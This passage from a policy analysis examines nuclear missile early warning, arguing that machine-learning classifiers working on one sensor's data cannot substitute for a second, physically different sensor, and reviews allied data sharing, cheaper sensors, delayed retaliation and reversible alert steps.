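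Iran's final report blames the operator's errors and does not cover the military's wider role. Canada also blames the command system and the decision to keep the airspace open. Canada had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking compensation for victims' families. But its main points follow from Iran's own timeline, and a safe system shouldn't depend on one crew setting a compass correctly.

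### How far the case applies to ballistic missiles

The accident differs from a ballistic missile warning in several ways. A Tor's missiles reach only 12 to 16 km, so its crew has seconds to act, whereas Iranian leaders could have several minutes' warning of a ballistic missile from Israel. A large fixed radar doesn't need to be realigned to north as a Tor does after each move, and its operators would soon notice a gross error in its direction because known satellites would appear in the wrong places. An airliner looks nothing like a warhead falling from space. A three- or four-person crew can fire an air-defence missile, while the decision to attack the bases in Iraq came from the Supreme Leader through a national security council.

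The officer was on high alert, received a reading that fitted what everyone expected, lost contact with the people who could have corrected it, and took the silence as a reason to act alone. The same could happen to the commander of a missile base, particularly if Iran had delegated authority to retaliate in case its leaders were killed or cut off. With conventional warheads, the result might be a mistaken attack on Israel. The danger would be far greater if Iran ever had nuclear weapons and delegated their use.

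### Machine learning in Iran's air defences

Nothing is publicly known about machine learning in any Iranian ballistic-missile warning system. According to some descriptions published before the 2026 war, artificial intelligence had made Iran's radars better at telling targets apart, but those descriptions did not include the programs' training data or error rates.

There is also no sign that machine learning played a part in the loss of flight 752. The Tor is a 1980s design, and air-defence radars of this kind typically use preset criteria to select which echoes to display as targets. According to Iran, the human operator judged that the aircraft was a missile.

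## Why a machine-learning verdict from one sensor cannot be cross-checked

No public evidence shows that India, Pakistan, North Korea or Iran uses machine learning to judge missile warnings. A government with only one type of sensor has an obvious reason to want it, though. If a classifier could tell missiles from false targets reliably enough, the lack of a second sensor would matter less. The main argument against relying on such a verdict is that nobody could cross-check it. The argument has four premises:

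1. The classifier computes its confidence score from the sensor's data, so the score adds no new observation.
2. The training data contain no real nuclear attacks, so nobody has measured the score's accuracy in one.
3. A second classifier working on the same data tends to make the same mistakes.
4. A person who sees only the classifier's verdict can't check it independently.

According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, existing warning systems use rule-based programs to identify launches. These programs also have only their sensors' data to work from, but engineers can usually trace why one raised an alarm, which is much harder with a large neural network.

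### The score adds no new observation

Someone who already had a classifier's input data and could interpret them perfectly would learn nothing from its score. If *D* is the data and *S* is a score computed from it, then

P(attack | *D* and *S*) = P(attack | *D*)

Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality. Processing can lose information about the world, but it can't add any.

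A classifier can still help a lot, because nobody can interpret the output of thousands of heat detectors perfectly in a few seconds. Each report from the illustrative sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 900. If a classifier removed nine-tenths of the sensor's false alarms without missing any more attacks, each report would multiply the odds by 9,000, with no new hardware in space.

But the improvement has a limit. If sunlight on a moving storm front produces the same measurements as a rising missile, any program will give both the same score. A radar could tell them apart because its echoes don't depend on sunlight.

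A good classifier does better than a simple brightness threshold because its training on thousands of past plumes and clouds captures how they usually look. But that training adds no information about the current event beyond what the sensor recorded.

### No real attacks to test it on

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports a common concern that too few nuclear crises have occurred to train AI systems effectively. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that a system without such data might draw false conclusions that look accurate. Both concerns apply more to programs that advise leaders in a crisis than to programs that recognise missiles. A missile's plume looks the same whatever warhead it carries, so test launches provide real examples. But the data do not include a full attack, with many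 missiles rising at once, perhaps on unusual paths, while the enemy jams or destroys sensors. Designers can simulate such an attack, but a good result shows only that the classifier handles the simulation. The concern about scarce data is therefore sound when estimating the chance of missing an attack, but weaker for false alarms, because a sensor records clouds, fires and glare every day in peacetime.

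### A second model on the same data

Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having separate teams write programs for the same task and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. This method, called N-version programming, works best if programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on a task close to missile warning in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

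Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide whether simulated radar echoes came from a threat that justified launching an interceptor. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million randomly generated cases and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

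Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. The test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California failed on all of those cases. Chance alone would probably not have produced even one shared failure between the two.

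The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem without copying each other. For example, a program can check whether three echoes lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The echoes are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. In a later paper, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent shared faults.

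The experiment shows that the programs' failure rates can't be multiplied together as if they were independent. Extra programs can still help, since no more than eight ever failed on the same case and a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. The researchers counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong, and most of these were intermediate results, so not every joint failure was a shared wrong decision to launch. The mistake of assuming independence matters more now that, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, AI has made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program.

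Recent studies have found that AI models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while picking among the wrong options at random would produce a match 33 percent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

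Voting can't remove errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but it was often outvoted.

A standard formula shows how little extra answers can add. If the errors of *n* answers have an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

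*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models that were estimating unfamiliar quantities. At that level, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average, 0.77, among three leading models forecasting events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

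All of these models learned from large and probably overlapping collections of text, so they are only indirect evidence about programs trained on infrared or radar data. For a closer comparison, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of image classifier on the same pictures. Models of similar design made similar errors, but the errors of some dissimilar designs were only weakly correlated. A warning centre might therefore benefit somewhat from a second model deliberately designed to differ from the first. However, Li, Sarna and Lin used only 2,000 training pictures and did not try to make the models accurate, so better models might share more of their remaining errors.

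These studies mostly measure mistakes on questions a model could have answered correctly. If one model mistakes a cat for a dog, a second may correct it, because the picture contains enough information to tell them apart. But an infrared image of a sunlit cloud may not contain enough information to rule out a missile. A second model then can't be expected to correct the first, however different its design, and two excellent models will probably agree on the wrong answer.

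### A person who sees only the verdict

Governments often promise to keep a human "in the loop", but whether that person can check a classifier depends on what they see and how much time they have. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially under stress. He adds that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information in front of them, and that a crisis may leave no time to ask. Hays (2026) argues in *On the Precipice* that nominal human oversight often collapses under time pressure.

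The value of a human check depends on how much more often people approve true alarms than false ones. Suppose officers approve 98 percent of a classifier's true alarms and 95 percent of its false ones. Their approval multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, so it adds almost no evidence. If they approved only 20 percent of the false alarms, their approval would multiply the odds by nearly five.

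To do that well, officers need information that the verdict leaves out. In 1979, American officers could examine the raw sensor data. In 1983, Petrov knew that a real attack would probably involve more than five missiles. This premise is true of a badly designed display but not of human review in general. A government could fix much of the problem by showing officers the images, the state of the sensor and the program's other possible explanations. Even then, officers could still mistake a convincing false plume for a real one.

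### A false plume scored at 99 percent

Suppose a government has an infrared warning satellite but no radar covering the same area. Sunlight strikes one storm cloud after another, and a bright spot seems to move across the satellite's images. The program that classifies these images can label the spot "missile", "fire", "aircraft" or "sunlit cloud". Sunlit clouds stayed still in its training images, so the moving spot fits "missile" best, and the program gives that label a score of 99 percent.

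The designers had tested the program on equal numbers of missiles and other heat sources, and 99 percent of the events with this score were missiles. The score therefore multiplies the odds of a missile by 99. In service, other heat sources far outnumber attacking missiles. If the ratio is a million to one, the odds of a missile after the report are 99 to a million, a probability of about 0.01 percent. An officer who read the score as the probability of an attack would overestimate it by a factor of about 10,000.

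The officer then runs two more models on the same images, and both also give a score of 99 percent. If the three models were independent, they would multiply the odds by 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000, and the probability of an attack would be 49 percent. But suppose the second model repeats 80 percent of the first one's mistakes about false plumes, and the third repeats 90 percent of the mistakes the first two share. Even if the two added models always recognise a real missile, their agreement with the first multiplies the odds by only about a further 1.4.

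The table also shows results for a crisis with one attacking missile for every thousand other bright spots. The last row assumes that a radar does cover the area and misses 10 percent of real missiles.

| Evidence | Probability of attack, calm | Probability of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One model gives a score of 99% | 0.01% | 9% |
| Three models do, wrongly treated as independent | 49% | 99.9% |
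| Three models do, with most errors shared | 0.014% | 12% |
| One model does, but a radar with a clear view reports nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

In the crisis, treating the models as independent makes an alarm that is probably false look like a nearly certain attack. Even the figure of 99 is too high for this plume, because the designers never tested the program on sunlit clouds that seemed to move.

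The same reasoning applies to a government that has only radars, such as Pakistan's or North Korea's. If three programs analyse the same false radar track, their agreement is not independent confirmation, because they all use the same echoes.

### How fusion can hide which sensor responded

A government with both types of sensor can lose the benefit of the second if a program merges their data into a single score. The Jamestown Foundation's study of Chinese research describes several designs of this kind. In one, researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang tried to speed up and automate detection by fusing data from several sensors. The study raises the concern that operators short of time may rely on a confident fused verdict instead of checking whether the sensors agree.

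Combining two sensors' evidence into one score can go wrong. Suppose a program multiplies their likelihood ratios, so that a higher score means stronger evidence of an attack.

| Case | Infrared ratio | Radar ratio | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors report a missile | 300 | 300 | 90,000 |
| Infrared reports a very bright missile, and radar with a clear view finds nothing | 900,000 | 0.1 | 90,000 |

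An officer who sees only the fused score can't tell these cases apart, though the alarm is confirmed in one and contradicted in the other. If both infrared ratios were accurate, the alarm would be equally credible in both cases. But a ratio of 900,000 is accurate only if false sources almost never produce such a signal, and designers can't establish that for sources they haven't thought of. A two-sensor rule guards against this overconfidence.

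Fusion does have advantages. According to Mishra and Reiner, NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 sensors and lets operators assess threats faster than when the data was in separate systems. That doesn't mean Pathfinder hides its sources or replaces the American two-sensor rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of an expert meeting, reports that participants thought using AI to merge early-warning data might make accidents more likely, though this was a judgement rather than a test result.

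A safer design would judge each sensor's data separately. Training slides from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024) give the example of a system for detecting radioactive shipments. One program searches video for a suspicious object, and another looks for radiation. A fixed rule reports a shipment only if both find something. The slides contrast this with an AI system that learns from both kinds of data and produces one decision.

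For missile warning, one program would analyse only infrared data and another only radar data, on separate computers. Each would record its verdict and the place, time, heading and number of missiles before receiving anything from the other. A short fixed rule would then compare the two records.

| Infrared verdict | Radar verdict | Result shown to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | Missile on a matching path | Confirmed by both types of sensor |
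| Missile | Missile on a different path | Two unconfirmed alarms |
| Missile | Nothing, with a clear view | Contradicted by radar |
| Missile | No view of the area | Unconfirmed |

The two programs would also need separate training. If engineers used the infrared program's verdicts to label examples for the radar program, the radar program could learn the infrared program's mistakes.

Using a separate program for each sensor gives up some sensitivity, because two faint signals might together reveal a real missile even if each is too weak to trigger its own program. A government could also run a fused program to track missiles and guide interceptors, as long as nobody counted its score as confirmation.

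### Ways to check a single sensor

The first premise doesn't rule out checking a detection with repeated scans, because each scan is a new observation. If random noise creates a false spot in 1 percent of scans, it will do so in four successive scans only once in 100 million attempts. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Chinese method that combines several scans and looks for each new signal where a real missile should appear next. But a sunlit cloud may still be there ten seconds later, so the scans would share the same error.

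Extra scans also take time. *Machine Learning For Distributed Acoustic Sensors* (2019) describes an optical-fibre system that needed 90 seconds of data to detect excavators reliably with no more than one false alarm a month. A missile warning system would need a different amount, but the hypothetical missile in the 2003 study of South Asia is above the clouds with its engine burning for only 35 to 65 seconds. A satellite that scanned every ten seconds would see it three to six times.

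A stronger objection is that one sensor could compare several infrared bands, because different heat sources have different spectra. If the sun and a hot object at 1,500 K (about 1,200°C) both radiated ideally, sunlight would be about five times as bright at 2.7 micrometres as at 4.3, and the hot object about 2.5 times. Real clouds, exhaust gases and air change these figures, but the comparison could still expose some reflections. Wildfire-detection satellites already use a similar method. They compare mid-wave and thermal infrared and filter out sun glint and hot surfaces, according to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026).

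A second band can therefore catch errors that a second program using only the first band would miss. But adding a band doesn't satisfy dual phenomenology, because both bands detect infrared light, often through the same telescope and data link.

Information about the political situation comes from outside the sensor, so it can give an independent reason to doubt an alarm. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) proposes models that estimate the risk of conflict and would give analysts data to compare rather than finished judgements. Such an estimate changes how likely an attack seems before an alarm, but it doesn't show whether a particular plume is real. It would stop being independent if the model counted the alarm itself as evidence of rising tension.

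India and Pakistan can observe each other's missile tests, and a classifier's record on those tests is useful evidence, but there are too few tests to prove very high reliability. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 percent confidence. A classifier that detected all 30 test launches it observed might still miss one missile in ten. Tests also tend to involve one missile at a time, without jamming.

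Peacetime provides more data on false alarms, because every half hour without a missile is another trial. Even so, showing that a system's false-alarm rate is below one per million half hours would take about 171 years without a false alarm. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly found that statistical testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that safety-critical software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming that different versions of the software fail independently at those rates.

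Designers can let a classifier return "unknown" when data look unlike anything in its training set. In the example of the false plume, this might have prevented the score of 99 percent. Suppose that, among objects that would otherwise get this score, the program abstained on half of the false plumes and 10 percent of the real missiles. A score of 99 percent would then multiply the odds by about 178 instead of 99. But abstaining works only when the data look unusual, and the most dangerous false plume looks ordinary. A real attack might also look unusual enough to make the program abstain.

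### Using AI to expose false alarms

Several writers think AI could make early warning safer. The nuclear security organisation NTI (2025) lists "improved warning confidence" among the opportunities, although more confidence helps only if accuracy improves too. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop Again* that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but they present this as a possibility, not a measured result. According to Hays, American researchers are already exploring AI to help distinguish real threats from space debris and solar reflections.

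Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, makes the most specific proposal, which is to use an algorithm to look for evidence that an alarm is false rather than to confirm attacks faster. The algorithm would present this evidence to decision-makers who are under pressure to believe the warning. Sankaran suggests training it on past false alarms and having it use more than technical data.

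A second program's value as a check depends mostly on the data it uses. If it only re-examined the same infrared images, it could correct mistakes in the first program's analysis, but new evidence would have to come from other sources, such as weather images, satellite orbits, notices of planned launches and the position of the sun. In 1983, for instance, a computer could have predicted when the sun would line up with the satellite and the missile field, and warned officers to expect glare.

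Such a program would be difficult to train because the famous false alarms are few and almost every one had a different cause. Detailed records of NORAD's 999 conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1983 would be better training data, if they survive, but India and Pakistan don't have access to them. A new warning network could instead record everyday glints, fires and satellite tracks, but this data would cover only common errors.

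The program would be more useful for casting doubt on an alarm than for confirming one. Suppose it finds an innocent explanation for 90 percent of false alarms and, by mistake, for 5 percent of real attacks. Finding an explanation would then cut the odds of an attack to about an eighteenth of their previous value, while finding none would multiply them by 9.5. For the false plume in calm times, finding none would raise the probability of an attack from 0.01 percent to only about 0.09 percent.

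An enemy who knew how the program worked could launch when the sun was in the right place for glare. The program should therefore add its explanation to the alarm and leave the alarm in place. The harm from a mistaken explanation depends on the government's plans. A government that intends to ride out an attack might lose some time to shelter people or use missile defences, while one that relies on launching before impact might lose its chance to launch.

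### How strong "cannot" is

Some checks on a single-sensor verdict are possible. More scans can remove random noise, a different model can correct some software errors, and a second infrared band can expose some reflections. Launch notices and knowledge of the political situation provide checks from outside the sensor.

A narrower claim is much easier to defend. No amount of analysis can turn one sensor's data into confirmation by a second type of sensor. If a false source produces the same measurements as a missile, or a fault corrupts the data before any program receives them, more models and reviewers may repeat the error. The narrower claim follows from the first premise alone, so it doesn't depend on the studies of shared errors, which show that extra models often add less than expected from their number.

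The root of the problem is reliance on one sensor, not machine learning. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) uses the 1983 alarm to illustrate the danger of AI false positives, but an officer relying on the same satellite images could have made the same mistake. Machine learning can make the lack of a second sensor easier to overlook, because several models can each give a high score to the same observation.

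## What could replace a missing second sensor

If further analysis can't confirm an alarm, a government can get a second observation from another source or change its plans so that an unconfirmed alarm does less harm. A substitute sensor must respond to a different physical effect from the sensor that raised the alarm and report before the missile lands. Leaders must also be willing to believe it during a war.

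### Warning data from an ally

Britain already relies on the United States for its second sensor. A radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire forms part of the American warning network, but Mian and colleagues noted in 2004 that Britain had no infrared warning satellites of its own. According to Hayes, the American rules list a British space operations centre among the recipients of the combined warning. Britain can easily accept this arrangement because its nuclear weapons are on submarines, which don't have to fire before an attack lands.

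South Korea and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons, are closer to the situation of a state that has only radars. *How Some U.S. Satellite Data Could Aid Japan and South Korea* (Panda, 2023) lists their radars' errors. When North Korea fired two missiles in February 2023, South Korea reported two, but Japan at first reported at least three. Two months earlier, Japan had reported one missile and South Korea two. In April 2022, neither country reported the launch of two missiles that flew low for only about 110 km. The first public report came from American authorities in Guam, presumably based on satellite data.

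Panda proposes that the United States send Japan and South Korea a processed assessment within a minute or two of detecting a launch. Panda would withhold the raw satellite data because North Korean hackers have broken into South Korean military systems. The three governments said in November 2022 that they intended to share warning data in real time, and they announced in December 2023 that they had begun.

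A similar service would be fast enough for India. An infrared satellite would detect a missile from Sargodha half a minute to a minute after launch, and an assessment could reach New Delhi one and a half to three minutes after launch. A radar at Ambala would need just under two minutes to produce a usable warning. The American report would arrive anywhere from slightly before the radar warning to about a minute after it, with at least two minutes of a five-minute flight left.

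Panda suggests that the report could include little more than the number of missiles and their likely type. To match it with a radar track and treat it as confirmation, officers would also need the time and place of the launch and the missile's heading. Panda would add data from regional radars where possible, which makes sense for missile defence. But if India's radar data went into the American assessment, a false Indian track might come back to New Delhi looking like independent confirmation.

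Fast assessments can also be wrong. In early 2022, NORAD misjudged a North Korean launch, and American authorities grounded civilian aircraft in the same minute that the sensors detected it. Panda cites this to show that such fast assessments are possible, but a foreign government without the raw data would have no way to check them.

Trust is the hardest problem, because an ally that fears a nuclear war might withhold a true report to stop its partner from launching. Suppose Indian officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the United States would do this, and that its satellites otherwise miss 10 percent of attacks. The chance of receiving no warning during an attack is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent. Silence from the United States would therefore cut the odds of an attack to about 28 percent of their previous value, whereas silence from a fully trusted satellite would cut them to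 10 percent. The American silence would still be useful evidence. But the United States could also end the service in a war, leaving India with only its own radars when it most needed a second source of warning.

Pakistan would have to get such data from China, and North Korea and Iran would have to get it from Russia or China. None of the three is publicly known to receive it.

### Warning data from a rival

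The United States and Russia came close to sharing warning data permanently. Around New Year 2000, when both governments worried that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers watched for launches together at an air force base in Colorado. In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would exchange processed reports of missile and space launches. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, relations worsened, and the centre never opened.

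Such a centre would be most useful for launches by third countries. In January 1995, American satellite data might have shown Russian officers that the unidentified rocket had taken off from land in Norway rather than from a submarine.

A rival's data is worth much less when the rival is the suspected attacker, because its government would report no launch whether or not it had just launched a surprise attack. Such a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as a report of no launch from a satellite with no view of the area.

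A rival can explain a launch that the other side has already detected. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but the agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles like the one India launched by accident in 2022. A call admitting an accident is fairly believable if radar shows one missile but much less so if it shows thirty, because an attacker would probably send more than one.

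Hayes suggests a more modest exchange, in which nuclear-armed states would share their warning procedures. This might help officers in one country predict how the other would react to a research rocket or a bomber flight, though it wouldn't confirm an alarm. It would also reveal less about what the sensors can detect than sharing live data would.

### Cheaper sensors

Some instruments not built for missile warning can also detect rockets. Weather satellites photograph the Earth in infrared, sensitive microphones pick up infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), and satellite-navigation receivers register changes in the upper atmosphere. All three respond to something other than radar echoes, so they are physically independent of radar, but most are too slow to confirm an attack in time.

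The table applies them to the hypothetical missile in the 2003 study of South Asia, whose engine burns above the clouds for 35 to 65 seconds. The percentages optimistically assume that a satellite always recognises the plume if it takes a picture during that time.

| Sensor | Speed | Result for a missile fired from Sargodha at New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Weather satellite covering the whole visible Earth | One picture every 10 minutes | 6–11% chance of photographing the plume |
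| Weather satellite aimed at one region | One picture a minute | 58–100% chance, usually in a single picture |
| Infrasound microphones at Ambala | Sound travels about 0.3 km per second | Signal arrives after 24 minutes |
| Satellite-navigation receivers | A pressure wave needs several minutes to reach the upper atmosphere | Signal probably arrives after impact, if at all |

Japan's Himawari satellites photograph the whole visible Earth every ten minutes. A picture showing nothing unusual would reduce the odds of an attack by 11 percent at most. The newer American weather satellites can photograph a chosen area every minute or faster, but they cover the Americas, and their operators usually aim this mode at storms. India's weather satellites take about half an hour to produce a full picture. A country could build a weather satellite to continuously monitor its neighbour's missile bases, but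 this would amount to building a simple warning satellite.

Infrasound travels too slowly to confirm an attack in time at any realistic distance. To report within two minutes of launch, a microphone would have to be within about 36 km of the launcher, usually inside the other country. Even a reliable detector would be of little use if the missile landed 19 minutes before the sound arrived.

Navigation signals pass through the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that contains free electrons. Water vapour from a rocket's exhaust removes some of these electrons, and the resulting hole slightly changes the signals' travel time. Receivers in Japan recorded such holes after North Korea launched large rockets in 1998 and 2009. Those rockets' engines were still burning when they reached the ionosphere. The missile in the South Asian study flies a flat path and burns out at roughly 35 km,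 far below the densest part of the layer, so only its pressure wave could disturb the electrons there. Solar storms also disturb these electrons, and armies often jam navigation signals in wartime.

Commercial infrared satellites are more promising, because a company could design them to take pictures every few seconds. The Indian firms Digantara and SatLeo Labs have proposed such satellites but don't yet operate a network that could watch Pakistan continuously. A foreign company's data would raise the same problem of trust as an ally's, because the company's government could order it to stop selling images during a war.

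Slow sensors can still help afterwards. If a radar reports a launch and nothing lands, infrasound records may show whether a rocket test or explosion occurred at the reported site. Engineers could use these results to correct the radar's software and label training examples for a classifier. Few warning networks have good labels for their false alarms, so this may be the best use for such instruments.

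### Waiting for a nuclear detonation

A government that plans to retaliate only after a nuclear explosion can use the explosion, instead of a second sensor, to confirm the launch. If a radar track predicts that a missile will land near Ambala at a certain minute, and instruments record a nuclear flash there then, two different physical effects fit one event. A state that has only radars can satisfy the logic of dual phenomenology this way, although the confirmation comes too late to be a warning.

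The United States keeps a separate network for detecting nuclear detonations. Hayes describes satellites with detonation sensors and a ground system that sends their reports to warning centres. The centres can then confirm that somebody has used a nuclear weapon and help establish who did.

India or Pakistan could detect explosions on its own territory much more cheaply. In the early 1960s, the United States placed optical sensors around roughly a hundred cities and bases and linked them by telegraph lines. A nuclear explosion's flash has two peaks of brightness, which an ordinary explosion lacks. But detonation sensors can raise false alarms. During the November 1965 blackout across much of the north-eastern United States, circuit faults made two of these sensors signal nuclear explosions in different cities. A second type of instrument, such as a seismometer, would guard against this. A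 seismometer 600 km away would register the shock from a large explosion near the ground in less than two minutes.

Waiting costs a government whatever it would have gained by firing first. Let *G* be that gain, and let *C* be the harm done by starting a nuclear war by mistake. Firing before impact makes sense only if

odds of an attack > *C* ÷ *G*

If the harm is ten times the gain, leaders should be at least 91 percent sure. In the earlier calculations with illustrative sensors, an alarm reached that level only when two independent sensors reported an attack during a crisis and officials were right about how likely an attack was before the alarm.

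Missiles that can survive an attack make *G* small. If a government would still have enough weapons after an attack, it gains almost nothing by firing early, and no realistic warning system could justify it. A government that expects to lose nearly everything in the first strike has a much larger *G*. Hidden launchers and submarines can therefore do more than another sensor to make a false alarm harmless.

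*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to delay retaliation even if the leader might be killed first. The plan, called "decide-under-attack", develops an idea of James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike. Submarine and land-based missile crews would prepare to launch, while bombers might stay on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces could still carry it out if the president were killed or cut off.

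Under this plan, if the forces fire unless they receive a cancellation, a broken link could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. Falcone and colleagues reply that other ways to send the cancellation would still work after a false alarm, since no warheads would have landed. That is a good answer in peacetime, but a weaker one in a conventional war, when bombs and jamming may already have cut several links. A safer version would require a confirmed nuclear explosion before the order took effect.

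They also rely on simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a Russian first strike. None of the four states has a force that large. Waiting best fits India, whose declared policy is already to retaliate, provided enough of its weapons and leaders survive. Pakistan could also wait before answering a suspected nuclear attack, even though it reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional one. Waiting is hardest for North Korea because so much depends on Kim Jong Un's survival. He would have to let someone else act after his death, and that person could act by mistake while he was still alive. Iran has no nuclear response to delay, and it has twice fired conventional missiles in response to attacks that had already landed.

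### The proposal to do without early warning

Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana went further in the Indian newspaper The Hindu in June 2004, proposing that India and Pakistan agree not to install nuclear early-warning systems at all. A reader, S. Lakshminarayanan, objected that without such a system "we will be taken unawares". The three physicists replied in July that a few minutes' notice would not be a useful warning, because it would leave too little time to check the signal, consult others and decide.

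They pointed out that a false signal would have to fool officers for only about three minutes to cause a disaster, or nine minutes for the most distant targets in the region. The American data used in earlier models gives a rough idea of how often an alarm might last that long. If alarms take 3.5 minutes to resolve on average, and their durations follow the exponential distribution those models assumed, 42 percent would remain unresolved after three minutes and about 8 percent after nine.

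They overstated part of their case when they wrote that American systems typically produced about 2,500 false alarms a year. That figure is close to the average number of routine conferences NORAD held each year, which isn't a count of false alarms. Their argument doesn't depend on the figure, though, since even one convincing false alarm in a crisis could be enough.

A more serious gap is that the physicists considered only two responses, firing nuclear missiles and firing interceptors. Leaders may also want a few minutes' notice to take shelter or disperse their forces. Someone walking briskly can cover about 300 metres in 200 seconds, enough to reach a bunker under the same building. A mobile missile launcher driving at 40 km per hour would cover about 2 km, and only if its crew were already in their seats with the engine running. Early warning can therefore help leaders take shelter,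 but dispersal has to begin hours earlier, in response to political or intelligence warning.

A leader who expects to survive an attack has less reason to fire before impact, so a warning system that sends leaders to a bunker could make waiting easier. This weakens the case for a ban. Connecting the same system to a launch plan would make waiting harder.

A ban would also be hard to define and verify. India already had the Green Pine radar in 2004 and has bought or built others since. The same radar can guide an interceptor, alert a city or support a nuclear launch, and an inspector couldn't tell from the antenna which use the owner intended. It might be more realistic for both countries to keep their radars and promise not to launch nuclear weapons on radar warning. Neither could verify the other's promise, but they would not have to give up missile defence or civil defence to keep it.

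### Limiting one sensor to reversible steps

A government can adopt such a rule on its own by deciding in advance which actions a warning from a single sensor may trigger. It could permit steps that do little harm if the alarm is false and that officers can undo when the alarm ends.

Some steps are less reversible than they look.

| Step | Harm if the alarm is false | How the other side might read it |
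|---|---|---|
| Sounding sirens and moving leaders to shelter | Disruption, and people learn to ignore the sirens | Possibly as preparation for an attack |
| Sending fighters into the air | Fuel and some risk of accidents | As defence or as the start of a raid |
| Firing interceptors | Wasted missiles and danger to aircraft | Possibly as incoming missiles |
| Moving mobile missiles out of their bases | Hours of work to reverse | As preparation for an attack |
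| Joining warheads to missiles | Greater risk of accident or unauthorised use | As preparation for a nuclear strike |

Firing interceptors is one of the more dangerous responses to an unconfirmed warning. An interceptor could hit an airliner, as the loss of flight 752 over Tehran showed, and that can't be undone. Mian and colleagues also warned that the other country's warning system might register a volley of interceptors as a nuclear attack. Crews may have to accept these risks when a missile is minutes away, but they should still check for civilian aircraft before firing.

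Visible preparations can make the other side more likely to believe its own false alarms. Suppose Pakistani officers put the probability of an Indian attack at one in a thousand, and then learn that Indian launchers have left their garrisons. If they think this is five times as likely before an attack as at other times, their estimate rises to five in a thousand. A false report from one illustrative sensor would then raise it to 82 percent, compared with 47 percent if the launchers had not moved. India might have moved them only as a precaution against a false alarm of its own.

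The longest flight in the South Asian study takes about 13 minutes, so an alert for a single reported missile could expire automatically after 15 minutes unless a missile landed or a new report arrived. Officers could then stand down without having to prove that the alarm was false. Quick expiry would also keep a precautionary alert from growing into a wider mobilisation.

Even harmless alerts lose their value if they come too often. At the illustrative sensor's rate of false alarms, a city would hear sirens about every three weeks. A government might reserve sirens for tracks that last for a set time, and use weaker reports only to wake senior officers and open a hotline. A classifier could sort alarms into these levels without anyone treating its score as confirmation, and its mistakes would then cause lost sleep or unnecessary trips to a bunker.

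Such a rule is easiest to keep in peacetime, since officers may relax the standard of evidence when tension rises, as Blair reported of NORAD. A government could guard against this by designing the launch system so that a warning report alone can't release weapons at any alert level. The rule would then depend less on the judgement of officers who expect an attack.

### Pledges of human control

Governments have mostly discussed the danger of AI in nuclear command as a question of who decides. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 24 February 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" (Ballawar, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, 2026).

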